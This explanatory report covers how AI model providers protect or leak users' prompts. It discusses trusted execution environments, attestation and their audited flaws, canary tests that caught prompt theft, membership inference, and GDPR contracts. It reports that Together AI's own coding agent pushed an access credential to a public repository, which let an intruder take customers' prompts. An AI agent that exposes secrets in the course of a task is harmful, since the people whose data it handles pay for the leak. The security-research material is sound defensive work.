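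### One prompt, from phone to server and back

Suppose the woman who takes lithium asks about ibuprofen through an assistant that runs in a TEE. Much of the work happens before she types.

The provider builds its source code into the program that the server will run, then hashes the program to get a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the program would give a completely different string. The provider adds the fingerprint to a public transparency log, from which it can't remove entries without others noticing.

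Researchers can't learn what the program does from its fingerprint, so they also need the program itself and preferably its source code. Matching the program to its source code can be awkward, because people who build the same code often get slightly different files. Their tools may insert the time or a folder name, for example. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone can build the published code and get the same fingerprint as the provider.

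When she presses send, this happens within a second or so:

1. Her phone sends the server a random number.
2. The server returns an attestation containing the fingerprint of the code in its TEE, the random number and a public key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the code in the TEE can decrypt it. The chip signs the attestation with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
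3. The phone checks the signature, the random number (so that nobody can reuse an old attestation) and whether the fingerprint is in the public log. If any check fails, it sends nothing more.
4. The phone encrypts her question with the public key. It usually sends the question through a relay that another company runs, which hides her network address from the provider.
5. The code in the TEE decrypts the question, runs the model, encrypts the answer for her phone and deletes both.

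### What the attestation proves

An attestation proves that a chip with a valid key signed a statement that code with a given fingerprint was running in a trusted execution environment (TEE). If the chip works as its manufacturer intended, only that code can read the user's question.

Attestation doesn't prove that the code is harmless. A program that copied every question to an advertising company would also have a fingerprint, and its attestation would be valid. Someone has to read the program to find out whether it does this.

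The attestation also doesn't cover what happens to data sent elsewhere. If the assistant searches the web for "lithium ibuprofen", the search engine receives those words. If the app saves the conversation to the provider's ordinary database so the user can reread it, the provider still has a readable copy.

Attested code can still let the operator in. Andrew Miller's *Is private inference real yet?*, a 2026 assessment of private inference services, describes how models hosted by Phala started up in May 2026 with a script that let the operator log in to the machine remotely. The script was part of the code that the hardware measured, so the attestation was correct. No check on the user's device could have fixed this, because it would only have confirmed that the server was running the code that let the operator in.

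### Which assistants use it, and who can check them?

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Each device encrypts a request only for servers whose software fingerprints are in Apple's public log. The servers have no remote login and no general-purpose logging, and only a preset list of measurements can leave them. Apple promises to publish the software image of every version it uses, along with tools that let researchers run a version of it on a Mac. It publishes only part of the source code.

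However, Apple may take up to 90 days after logging a fingerprint to publish the software behind it. Until then, phones can send questions to code that no outsider has examined. If Apple never published the software, outsiders could see that the logged fingerprint had no matching release.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's review of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, praised much of the design but objected that Apple effectively owns the keys that sign its attestations, so they give users only limited guarantees. Apple also makes the chips, writes the server software and supplies the phone software that checks the attestations.

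Meta built Private Processing so that WhatsApp could summarise messages and suggest replies without Meta reading them. The system uses AMD and Nvidia chips, so Meta makes the promise to users but other companies vouch for the hardware. The app compares the server's fingerprint with a log that a third party keeps. Meta also promised users a record of the requests their phones had made, and promised researchers the server's software image and some of its source code.

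In May 2026, according to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), Meta extended the system to Incognito Chat, a text-only way to talk to its assistant. Meta has designed these chats so that it can't read them, but in most countries it uses ordinary conversations with its assistant to choose ads.

Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run some Pixel phone features. It also uses TEEs and attestation, and the security firm NCC Group assessed it at Google's request. But according to *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper proposing an open alternative, Google's guarantees are hard to verify because the system is closed source and researchers have no program file to inspect.

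Confer is a smaller service run by Moxie Marlinspike, who built the encrypted messaging app Signal. The Next Web's *Signal's Moxie Marlinspike says AI safety is building mass surveillance* (2026) reports that he said in October 2026 that only users can read their Confer chats and that he can't. Confer publishes its server software so that outsiders can rebuild it and compare fingerprints. Marlinspike added that Claude and ChatGPT are not private services, although their providers could build one.

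The browser company Brave began testing private inference in its assistant, Leo, in November 2025, using models that a company called NEAR AI runs in TEEs. In the first version, Brave checked the attestation itself and showed the user a label. Brave planned to move the check into the browser later, but until then users have to rely on Brave's word. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, offers Model Vault, in which a customer doesn't share its servers with other customers. This protects a customer from other customers, but it would need an attestation to check whether it is also protected from Cohere.

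OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers in November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted outside isolated hardware whose security customers can verify. The product is in alpha and doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT, and OpenAI has given no date for a general release. During its fight over the 20 million chats, OpenAI wrote that its long-term plans included encrypting ChatGPT messages on the user's device (quoted in *private ai clouds are the future of inference*).

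| System | Who can use it | What the user's side can check | What outside researchers can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Owners of supported Apple devices | The device checks the fingerprint against Apple's public log | Software images of all versions, some source code |
| Meta Private Processing | WhatsApp users | The app checks the fingerprint against a third party's log | Software images, some source code |
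| Google Private AI Compute | Owners of recent Pixel phones | The phone checks an attestation | No source code or program file |
| Confer | Anyone | The app checks an attestation | Published server software |
| Brave's Leo (first version) | Testers of Brave's browser | Nothing directly, because Brave does the check | NEAR AI's published code and attestations |
| Cohere Model Vault | Businesses | Depends on whether Cohere supplies attestations | Not clear from its description as a dedicated service |
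| OpenAI Private Inference | A few business customers | Attestation of the isolated hardware | Little so far |

Others are following. Sun and Guzzo (2026), in *Private AI*, described a similar project at TikTok.

### When the check passes and the data still leaks

The most detailed public evidence about such systems comes from an audit Meta commissioned before launching Private Processing. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them severe. Several would have let an attacker read messages while the attestation still looked valid.

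One problem was that the server loaded some configuration files after the hardware had taken the fingerprint, so the fingerprint didn't include them. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those files to make the server run extra code, for example to copy every message elsewhere, and the phone would still have seen the correct fingerprint. Meta now restricts what those files can contain. A similar gap let the underlying machine describe fake hardware devices to the TEE, and those devices could have read its memory.

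Meta's app used to rely on the chip's own statement, in its attestation, about which security updates it had installed. A compromised chip with old, vulnerable firmware could therefore have falsely reported that it was up to date. This matters because machines with known flaws can remain in service. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, some vulnerable machines still passed as trusted in 2022, months after researchers had disclosed the flaws. The app now takes the update level from a certificate signed by AMD.

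Before the audit, Meta's attestations also didn't include a random number from the phone. Anyone who broke into one TEE once could have saved its attestation and keys, set up a fake server anywhere and shown the old attestation to every phone that connected. The phones would have encrypted their messages for the attacker.

Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems and partly fixed four. It left the other eight, which were minor, unfixed and explained why. Trail of Bits concluded that TEEs can support private AI features if developers get hundreds of details right, and expected other companies' systems to have similar flaws.

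*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes what happened at two smaller providers in November 2026 when developers got the details wrong.

OpenRouter, a reselling service, disconnected Phala and other providers after planted secrets showed that someone was misusing prompts. Phala sells only TEE-based inference, but the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attacker also needed to break into a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. An open source developer had already reported similar problems with Phala's live traffic.

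NEAR AI's TEE was working, but the program running inside it, a widely used model server called SGLang, had a flaw. SGLang has an administrative function that can turn data it receives into running code. Administrators are supposed to protect this function with a password, but NEAR AI had never set one. Between 6 and 8 November an attacker exploited a second flaw, in NEAR AI's own software, and ran malicious code. The published code contained the vulnerability, so the attestation was accurate and gave no warning.

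### Who reads the code?

Volunteers had read NEAR AI's code. A company called teemoon, which makes an app for the service, has reviewed dozens of its software versions since July. In August it noted that the administrative functions needed no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's own software blocked access to them from the internet. But it missed the function that could run code and the flaw that let an outsider reach it.

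Four volunteer code reviews since March, one of them Miller's, also missed a weakness in Venice, a service that resells private inference. The key used to encrypt the answer travelled outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrote it each time. An insider could have substituted another key and read the answer. KTibow, the researcher who reported this, also pointed out that an insider could add an instruction to repeat the whole conversation in the answer.

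Miller knows of one professional audit of the software these providers share, from 2025, and of no bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders who report flaws) that covers them. Apple and Meta both say that their bug bounties cover, or will cover, their private AI systems, and Meta also paid for an audit. Large companies can therefore offer better evidence than a small provider whose whole business is privacy, although the small provider may publish more of its code.

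His method of auditing is to look for anything that the operator could change without the attestation showing it. For a reader comparing services, his two articles suggest several questions:

- Does a public record show every change to the code that handles prompts?
- Do users get notice before a new version runs, or can the operator switch versions at once?
- Does any login, debugging mode or administrative function give the operator a way in?
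- Does anything important, such as the key for the answer, travel outside the encryption?
- Does the user's own device check the attestation, or does a reseller do it?

In *Is private inference real yet?*, Miller rated NEAR AI above Phala partly because NEAR AI publicly recorded changes to its software. This record later let outsiders see which version had been running during the attack, but it did not reveal that the version had a security flaw.

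### What if the provider opens the server?

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are useful because they separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains. A provider with physical access to the chip may be able to undo that separation.

In autumn 2025 academic researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the memory protection in Intel and AMD servers. Each involved placing a small device between the processor and its memory. The equipment cost roughly $50 to $1,000, which a company that runs data centres could easily afford. TEE.fail also recovered keys used to sign attestations, which would let an attacker produce valid-looking attestations for code that isn't running in a TEE.

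Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to withstand attacks of this kind. That is a fair answer for a customer worried about hackers or other tenants of the same cloud, who can't easily touch the server. It is weaker here, because the promise being checked comes from the company that owns the building. Trail of Bits made the same point about Meta's Private Processing, and Meta had to add controls over which processors the app would accept.

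Apple designed its system to withstand some attackers with physical access. It photographs each server's components in high resolution, then seals the server with a switch that detects tampering. An outside observer monitors the checks when the server reaches the data centre. Apple also tries to make it hard to target a particular person by attacking a single server. A relay hides the user's IP address, the request doesn't identify the user, and the phone encrypts it for only a small set of servers.

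Suppose there are 1,000 servers and each phone encrypts a request for 20 of them, chosen at random. An attacker who has broken into one server can read at most 2% of requests. If the woman sends 50 requests, he has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of being able to read at least one. But he can't direct her requests to his server, and he won't know which ones are hers unless her words identify her, which attacks on de-identified chats have shown sometimes happens.

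Even with these protections, a provider that controls its own buildings can cheat. A provider that keeps ordinary logs can start using them for ads by changing a setting, but here somebody would have to tamper with sealed machines, and several employees would probably know. In the simple model of a provider that cares only about money, this raises the chance of discovery and makes it much harder to call the breach a mistake.

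Attestations also depend on digital signatures that nobody can forge. According to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026), in December 2026 the US National Security Agency advised an immediate move to quantum-resistant encryption, after OpenAI and Anthropic privately found advances in breaking codes. Zvi adds that, as far as anyone outside knows, current encryption has not been "cracked". An attacker who broke the signature scheme could forge new attestations. Broken encryption would be worse in one way, because an attacker who had recorded the woman's encrypted question years earlier could then read it.

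### Who checks the app?

The woman's phone carries out the checks, but the provider usually wrote the app, and a dishonest provider could send out one that skips them. Landau argues in *Web-based cryptography is always snake oil* that encryption makes no sense if the company it protects against also distributes the encryption software. His argument is mainly about websites, which can send different code on each visit, but he applies it to WhatsApp and Signal too.

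Apps are easier to check than websites. Many people receive the same app, and researchers can take copies apart, so they might find a version that sent users' questions elsewhere. This makes it harder to target one person without leaving evidence. An independent app is better still, and teemoon's app for NEAR AI shows that another company can build one. Landau's objection therefore makes an attestation less valuable but not worthless, and it applies most strongly to private assistants used in a browser.

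Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that encryption can keep a message from the company that carries it, but nobody can guarantee what happens after it arrives on a phone. They are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the device, and question whether trusted execution environments (TEEs) solve the problem for features that use a company's servers.

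The ACLU, a US civil liberties group, has published a similar argument about Meta in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*. According to the summary, confidential cloud computing rests on "shaky foundations", especially against a company as powerful as Meta, and people who want AI in their chats should run it on their own devices.

Running a model locally protects users better, if they can do it. A question about lithium never leaves the phone, so the user doesn't need a promise about the server. But the most capable models need far more memory than a phone has, which is why companies such as Apple built their private clouds. The critics are also defending a higher standard than most assistants meet. Meta's system adds a new risk to WhatsApp messages, which Meta previously couldn't read at all, but a trusted execution environment (TEE) removes a risk for someone who would otherwise type the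 same words into an ordinary chatbot.

### Could a provider compute on data it can't read?

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the chip. The user encrypts her question, the provider runs the model on the encrypted text, and only she can decrypt the answer.

A provider can compute on a number without learning what it is. Suppose a user wants the provider to double the number 5. She adds a secret number, 70, and sends 75. The provider doubles that and returns 150. She subtracts twice her secret, 140, and gets 10. Real schemes let the provider carry out long chains of additions and multiplications on encrypted numbers, and a language model's computation is essentially such a chain.

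This approach is slow. THOR, a 2025 system, produces only about 0.2 tokens (pieces of words) per second, according to *OpenPcc*, so a 300-token answer would take 25 minutes. Another approach splits the computation among several computers so that no single one sees the question. SPRINT, a 2026 system that combines this with differential privacy, requires developers to fine-tune the model before using it. These methods may suit short, valuable calculations, but they can't yet run a general assistant at a useful speed.

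A different idea is to keep the TEE and replace human code review with a mathematical proof that the code retains nothing. One way to state the requirement is that for any two questions q and q′,

state after answering q = state after answering q′

where "state" means everything left on the server once it has sent the reply. If the two are always identical, nothing on the server can depend on what the woman asked. A second condition has to rule out leaks while the server is working, by requiring that everything it sends out, apart from the encrypted answer, is also the same for both questions.

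Researchers have proved properties like these for small systems. In 2009 an Australian team proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification. The software that runs an assistant is much larger, and includes drivers and firmware that outsiders may not be able to read.

The requirement also has to allow exceptions. A provider normally counts the tokens in each reply to charge for it, and a long answer takes longer to send, so the length of a conversation leaks even if its words don't. Many services keep parts of recent prompts in memory to speed up the next request, which violates the requirement outright. The proof also assumes that the chip behaves as its designers described, an assumption the 2025 attacks broke. Such a proof would still have been useful at NEAR AI, because it would have failed as long as an outsider could make the server run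 new code.

### How does a provider catch misuse if it can't read chats?

Providers look for people who use their models to plan attacks or write malicious software. A system whose chats nobody else can read could protect those people too. With such a system, OpenAI would have had no chats to give the Canadian police after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic required business customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports. OpenAI said it could offer its most advanced models without keeping data.

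OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that checking each request separately, as the company's existing system did, can miss someone who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests or several accounts. To address this, OpenAI's Private Safety Processing uses automated software to look across related requests. The content stays on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's, encrypted so that only the customer's keys can unlock it. OpenAI's staff see the type and severity of a suspected problem but not the text. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more, for instance to appeal.

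US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for people to review, even for customers with a zero data retention agreement.

The alert also releases some information. If it used 20 categories and five severity levels, it could take 100 values, or less than seven bits. That is far too little to carry the text of a conversation, but the category alone can be sensitive when only one person uses the account. An attestation could let customers confirm that nothing else leaves, if somebody can inspect the monitoring code. A provider will be reluctant to publish that code in full, because people who want to avoid the monitoring would read it too.

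In September 2026 Anthropic announced its own version for businesses, which keeps the data in the customer's cloud account under the customer's keys. According to *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, automated monitoring sends its findings directly to the customer, and Anthropic's staff need not read anything. This works well when an employee misuses the model, but not when the company itself does, because only the company receives the alerts.

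In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that tools such as attestation can improve both privacy and safety, and that the supposed choice between them is partly a result of how companies have built their systems. According to The Next Web, Marlinspike believes providers are building the largest system of mass surveillance in history by scoring everything users do and sending the worst of it to human reviewers. He would go further than Tetali and train narrow models to monitor the general ones for bad tendencies, instead of monitoring users.

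Marlinspike's proposal would help with a model that behaves badly on its own. It is less clear whether it would help when a model follows a user's harmless-looking request, which is the case OpenAI's system is for. A provider of private inference therefore has to accept either some automated monitoring or a somewhat higher risk of misuse, and should tell users which it has chosen.

### Keys that work for only one purpose

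Private inference suits cases where a chat is used only to produce an answer. But providers also want to learn from many chats together, which requires collecting data and keeping it for a while. Google's confidential federated analytics ties such data to a stated use by releasing the decryption key only to programs that match a policy fixed before the data left the user's device.

Imagine an assistant that used the system to count how many people ask about drug interactions:

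1. The provider publishes the counting program and a policy. The policy lists the fingerprints of the programs that may decrypt the data, and what each may do. Both go into a public log.
2. A key service, which itself runs in a TEE, creates the keys. The woman's phone checks the service's attestation and confirms that the policy is in the log.
3. Her phone encrypts the question about lithium and attaches the policy. The provider can store the result but can't read it.
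4. The counting program starts in another TEE and presents its attestation. The key service compares the fingerprint with the policy, allows decryption if they match, and records the use.
5. The program counts the questions, adds noise for differential privacy and releases only the total.

Suppose the marketing team wants to use the stored questions to choose ads. It writes a new program, but the key service won't release the key because the program's fingerprint isn't on the list. The team could publish a new policy, but that would apply only to data phones encrypt afterward, and anyone watching the log could see the change.

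This is the closest thing in use to a technical form of purpose limitation. With purpose-bound keys, new terms or a new owner can't change the rule for data the provider already holds. The scheme also shows whether anyone added the noise, which a published total alone does not. The key service can also stop the program from running repeatedly on the same data, so the provider can't quietly exceed its privacy budget.

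The system still proves which code runs on the data, not what purpose the code serves. A policy that allows "any program that Google signs" would pass the same checks while limiting almost nothing, so an outsider has to read the policies as well as the programs. How well the total protects individual privacy depends on the program's epsilon, the parameter that limits how much the total can reveal about any one person. The physical attacks on TEEs also apply here and could be more serious, because stored data from many people are worth more to an attacker than one question that the server deletes a second later.

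Google has used the system to find words missing from the dictionary of its phone keyboard, Gboard. It has also combined the system with a language model that runs inside the TEE and sorts recordings from the Pixel phone's Recorder app into topics, a task close to what a provider would want to do with chats. But in both cases the phone can encrypt the data before Google receives them. The provider of an ordinary assistant receives chats in readable form to answer them, and a policy attached afterwards would restrict only the copies it covered.

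## Can outsiders catch a broken promise?

Few assistants run on hardware that lets outsiders verify what happens to a chat. Outsiders can't see inside the other providers' servers, but they control what they type and can sometimes see where it ends up.

### Two million planted secrets

Mehta planted canaries, unique made-up strings, to see whether summaries copied their sources. A canary can also be bait, such as a password that nobody would try unless they had read the prompt containing it. HD Moore, the chief research officer of the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos, sent about two million prompts with such bait to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), he reported breaches at three providers, stolen prompts, and zero data retention (ZDR) settings that companies had ignored.

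The bait included access keys to an empty Amazon cloud account, passwords for remote computers, unique web links and references to private code. Each secret went into one prompt to one provider, and Moore controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use it (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). When someone used a secret, he could look up which prompt it came from.

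False alarms are very unlikely with this design. If a link ends in 20 random letters and digits, it has about 10³¹ possible forms, so nobody will open it by accident. However, the bait can't show who read the prompt, because a request may pass through several companies on its way to the model.

### Stolen prompts

None of the three breached providers knew about its intruder until the researchers contacted them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest breach, the researchers sent the provider a couple of hundred fake keys during a few short periods in late October, and the intruder took all of them. Some of those keys were in requests that the provider rejected before any model ran, which suggests that the intruder was copying requests as they arrived.

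In the other two breaches, the stolen requests included some marked ZDR, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), from the Chinese-language edition of the news site anoni.net. This doesn't prove that the providers were storing those requests, since an intruder can copy traffic as it arrives, even if the provider deletes it a second later. Moore commented that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". A stranger still got the customers' words, but through weak security rather than a decision to use them for something else.

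A theft can also reveal what a provider was doing with customers' prompts. Together AI, which runs models for other businesses, notified customers in *Security event* (2026) that some prompts from June and July had leaked. According to Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026), the company's AI coding agent had put an access credential into a public code repository, and an intruder used it to download a private collection of customers' prompts. Five of the stolen items were researchers' decoys.

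Together said it had collected the samples with authorisation, for software testing. The prompts leaked by accident, but Together had kept them deliberately. Keeping them broke no promise if Together meant that its customers had authorised it, but a manager's approval would not settle the question.

### Companies the customer never chose

Sellers on an online marketplace got some of the bait without breaking into anything. They offered access to models at the lowest prices, switched on logging and kept what customers sent. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand, then tried several of the fake Amazon keys from the same computer.

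One of those keys had gone to a different service, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The service has since told Dragos that it stopped. The researchers traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems they couldn't identify, as well as a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

Respectable companies depend on subcontractors too. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a security incident at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other firms, exposed some chats with the assistant in Notion, a note-taking app. These users had chosen Notion, and many had probably never heard of Fireworks.

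If the woman who takes lithium asks a pharmacy's chatbot about ibuprofen, the pharmacy might send her question to a reseller, which sends it to a hosting company. A canary, or planted bait, in the question could show that somebody in the chain misused it. Finding out who would take further tests that send different bait by different routes.

### The lab that opened the links

The strongest evidence of a company ignoring its customers' settings concerns a Chinese AI lab. Between July and October, the lab's software opened the planted links from more than half of the prompts that researchers sent to its models. The rate was about two-thirds for requests marked zero data retention (ZDR) or "no data collection", so the settings apparently made no difference. The software also opened links from prompts that the researchers had sent to American companies hosting the lab's models.

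Dragos didn't name the lab in its report. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the firm later identified it as MiniMax.

According to the anoni.net article, MiniMax replied to OpenRouter, the reselling service, on 24 November. It said its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some of the requests forwarded to it, stored them in a security log and automatically opened some of them. It acknowledged that some of those requests were ZDR requests. The company said it had turned the monitoring off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored addresses. It said it found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties in the requests it checked.

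Many online services check links for danger, which is a legitimate purpose, but the timing fits this explanation less well. 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, reports that the links were opened 40 to 130 hours after the researchers sent them. That is too late to protect the user who received the answer, though it could help the company find people misusing its models. Either way, MiniMax had kept part of a prompt after answering it, which a ZDR setting is supposed to prevent. A link can also be as sensitive as the rest of the message. If the woman had pasted a private link to her blood test results, the monitoring software might have opened them.

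Twenty-four days after the researchers sent one prompt, somebody posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. They may have belonged to staff investigating the complaint, but Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so somebody still had the rest. The Hacker News concludes that the person was reading a cached copy of the full prompt. If the lab was MiniMax, the link could also have come from its log of web addresses, which would have contained the whole link but not the text around it.

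Software on a different cloud service later tried to copy private code mentioned in the prompts, but only for prompts sent to MiniMax's models. This is harder to reconcile with MiniMax's explanation, because a link scanner wouldn't normally do that. But the researchers observed only the attempt, and can't tell whether MiniMax, a contractor or a thief was behind it.

### How OpenRouter responded

OpenRouter announced on 22 November, in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), that it had disconnected three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It also made 125 endpoints ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR). An endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model, so a single company can have many. Some of these changes were precautionary, so 125 isn't a count of proven violations. OpenRouter said it had found no breach of its own systems.

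OpenRouter still hadn't named the three providers by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the English version of the anoni.net article, although Miller's account of the breaches includes Phala. Customers therefore have to rely on OpenRouter's notification or the provider's statement to learn whether their supplier was involved.

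OpenRouter is adapting the researchers' method to run such tests continually, and says endpoints must pass validation before it restores their zero-data-retention status. Regular tests make a broken promise more likely to be discovered, and a provider that fails one could lose OpenRouter's customers. But the tests will cover only companies that sell through OpenRouter, and nobody has announced similar testing of the big consumer assistants.

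Dragos sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about their suppliers. But MiniMax and Together both confirmed part of what the researchers found, and OpenRouter lost suppliers by acting on it.

Canaries can catch a leak that attestation misses. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that an intruder in November could have observed requests on one server, including those made in the company's confidential mode.

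### What the browser sends to trackers

Some data goes to other companies directly from the user's device, which makes the sharing easier to catch. A tester can open an assistant in a browser, type an unusual phrase and record every request the browser makes. The tester can then check whether the phrase or the chat's address appears in any request to an advertising or analytics firm.

In 2026, IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, studied nine assistants and found that chat links, chat titles and some prompts were going to trackers, companies whose code records what visitors do on a page.

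Assistants usually give a chat a title that summarises it. The woman's might be "Taking ibuprofen with lithium", which reveals nearly as much as her question. A link to the chat should open only for her if the chat is private, but if she has made it shareable, anyone with the link may be able to read all of it.

Such a finding doesn't show that the provider sold anything. Analytics code often records each page's address and title automatically, so a developer could expose a chat's title by accident. The provider's terms may also count the tracker as a subcontractor, in which case sending it data wouldn't break a promise that data is "not sold or shared". But a person who typed a medical question to get an answer would hardly expect an analytics firm to receive it, and a provider can violate purpose limitation without bad intent.

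Recording a browser's traffic also misses anything a provider sends from its own servers. If an assistant's chat titles stop going from the browser to trackers, outsiders can't tell whether the provider has stopped sharing them or now sends them from its servers.

Users can also see ads, so a tester can run an experiment on them. She could open 20 new accounts, mention beekeeping in one chat on each of ten chosen at random, then use all 20 in the same way and note which ads appear. Suppose those ten accounts all get ads for beekeeping equipment and the other ten get none. If the chats had no effect on the ads, the chance of having randomly picked exactly the ten accounts that got them would be 1 in 184,756, because there are 184,756 ways to pick ten accounts from 20. The result would be strong evidence that a provider had broken a promise not to use chats for advertising.

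### Was a message used for training?

It is much harder to find out whether a provider trained a model on someone's chats. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training raises the probabilities of the text it learns from. Someone running a membership inference test measures how predictable a text is to the model and concludes that the text was in the training data if the score is unusually high.

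But a text may be predictable to a model for other reasons. "Can I use ibuprofen for a sore knee?" would be predictable to almost any model, because people have written similar sentences many times. The tester therefore has to know the false-positive rate, the chance that the test would flag her message if the model had never trained on it.

Researchers can measure how a user's message changes a small model by training it twice, once with the message and once without. Nobody outside the company can do that for a commercial assistant, because they don't have the rest of its training data and a second training run would cost far too much.

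Testers sometimes compare the message with text written after the model's training ended, which can't have been in its training data. But newer text mentions newer events and products, which alone may make it harder for the model to predict. The test can then look accurate when it is only distinguishing old text from new. For reasons like this, Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr argued in 2024 that membership inference can't prove that a company trained on a person's data.

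Suppose a provider trained on 1% of the messages that people test, and the test catches 20% of those. If the test's false-positive rate is 0.1%, about two-thirds of the positive results are correct. If the rate is 2%, only about 9% are. A tester who doesn't know which rate applies can't tell whether a positive result is probably right or probably wrong.

### Why a random string works better

A tester can avoid this problem by making the evidence herself:

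1. She has a computer generate 1,000 random strings, such as 12-digit numbers, and pick one of them at random.
2. She publishes a hash of the list and of the choice, so that she can't change either later without others noticing.
3. She types the chosen string into a chat that the provider has promised not to train on. She never uses the other 999 anywhere.
4. When the provider releases a new model, she measures how probable it finds each of the 1,000 strings in the same sentence, and ranks them.

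If the provider kept its promise, the model can't depend on which string she picked. The chosen string is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so by chance it comes first once in 1,000 times and lands in the top ten once in 100. The 999 unused strings provide the comparison, so she doesn't need a second model that never saw the chat.

She can strengthen the test by planting several strings, each with its own list. With 20 strings, about two should rank in the top tenth of their lists by chance. Eight or more would rank that high by chance only about once in 2,400 tests. But if 50 people each run the original test on an honest provider, there is a 5% chance that at least one finds her string in first place. Testers should announce their tests in advance and publish negative results too.

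The test is good at avoiding false accusations but poor at catching providers that broke their promise. A model seldom memorises something it saw once among trillions of words. Planting the string in many chats helps, but providers commonly remove duplicates, and a filter for account numbers might delete the 12 digits. A sentence of random ordinary words would be more likely to survive such a filter. The tester also needs the model's probabilities for text she chooses, which many assistants don't provide. Without them, she can only ask the model to complete the string, which works only if the model has learned it very well.

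Even if a test suggests that a model was trained on a user's chat, the provider may not have broken its promise. For example, the user may have given a thumbs up that let OpenAI train on the whole conversation. Testing the main model also wouldn't show whether the provider had trained a safety filter on flagged chats.

### A researcher's private Codex data

In September 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that it had benefited from a researcher's private data in Codex, its coding agent. Whether or not it did, the case shows that a company may be unable to clear itself even with access to its own records.

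A planted string would probably not have settled the question. It can show that a model trained on a particular text, but research data is valuable mainly for its ideas. An employee might read a promising method and try it, or a model might learn the method without being able to reproduce a line of the original. The researcher also can't pick an idea at random from 1,000 equally likely ones, as they could with a string. If OpenAI later publishes a similar method, its staff may have thought of it independently, as often happens in research.

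The useful evidence in such a case would be internal, such as records of who opened the data and when. A provider that logs every access can show that nobody on the relevant team looked. Without such a log, its most honest answer may be that it doesn't know, and OpenAI's position was at least more believable than a denial it couldn't support.

### Why finding nothing proves little

A canary works only if somebody reads the prompt and then uses the bait. Let s be the share of prompts that a provider misuses and u the chance that a misused prompt leaves a trace the tester can see. With n planted prompts, the chance of catching the provider at least once is

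1 − (1 − s × u)ⁿ

If a provider misuses one prompt in 1,000, and one misused prompt in 100 leaves a trace, a tester who sends 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of catching the misuse. A tester who sends 100,000 has a 63% chance. But if the provider uses the prompts only to train a model or study its customers, and never touches the links or passwords in them, the misuse leaves no trace, and the tester can't catch it with any number of prompts.

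If 100,000 prompts turn up nothing, the tester can be fairly confident that s × u is below about three in 100,000. But she can't tell whether s or u is small, because a provider that reads every chat without touching the bait would give her the same result as one that reads none.

A provider could also treat test prompts differently from real ones. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution during it, and a stream of automated prompts full of Amazon keys is probably easier to spot than an emissions test. Testers can make detection harder by imitating ordinary users, but they can't know whether the provider can still tell them apart.

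An attempt to use a planted password can prove that somebody misused a prompt, as when a stranger in France tried to log in with one. If nobody had tried the password, the woman would still not know whether an analyst had read her question about lithium or an advertising system had used it.

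## What do contracts, audits and regulators add?

A tester using planted strings can observe a provider only from outside. A contract can give a customer the right to inspect the provider's internal operations, and a regulator can demand an inspection without a contract. Companies that buy access to an assistant get far more of these rights than the people who type into it.

### What a business customer can get

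Take the pharmacy whose chatbot runs on a provider's model. Under the GDPR the pharmacy is normally the "controller" of its customers' questions, because it decides what they are for, and the provider is its "processor". Article 28 requires a contract between them. The contract must oblige the provider to:

- use the data only on the pharmacy's documented instructions, unless the law requires something else
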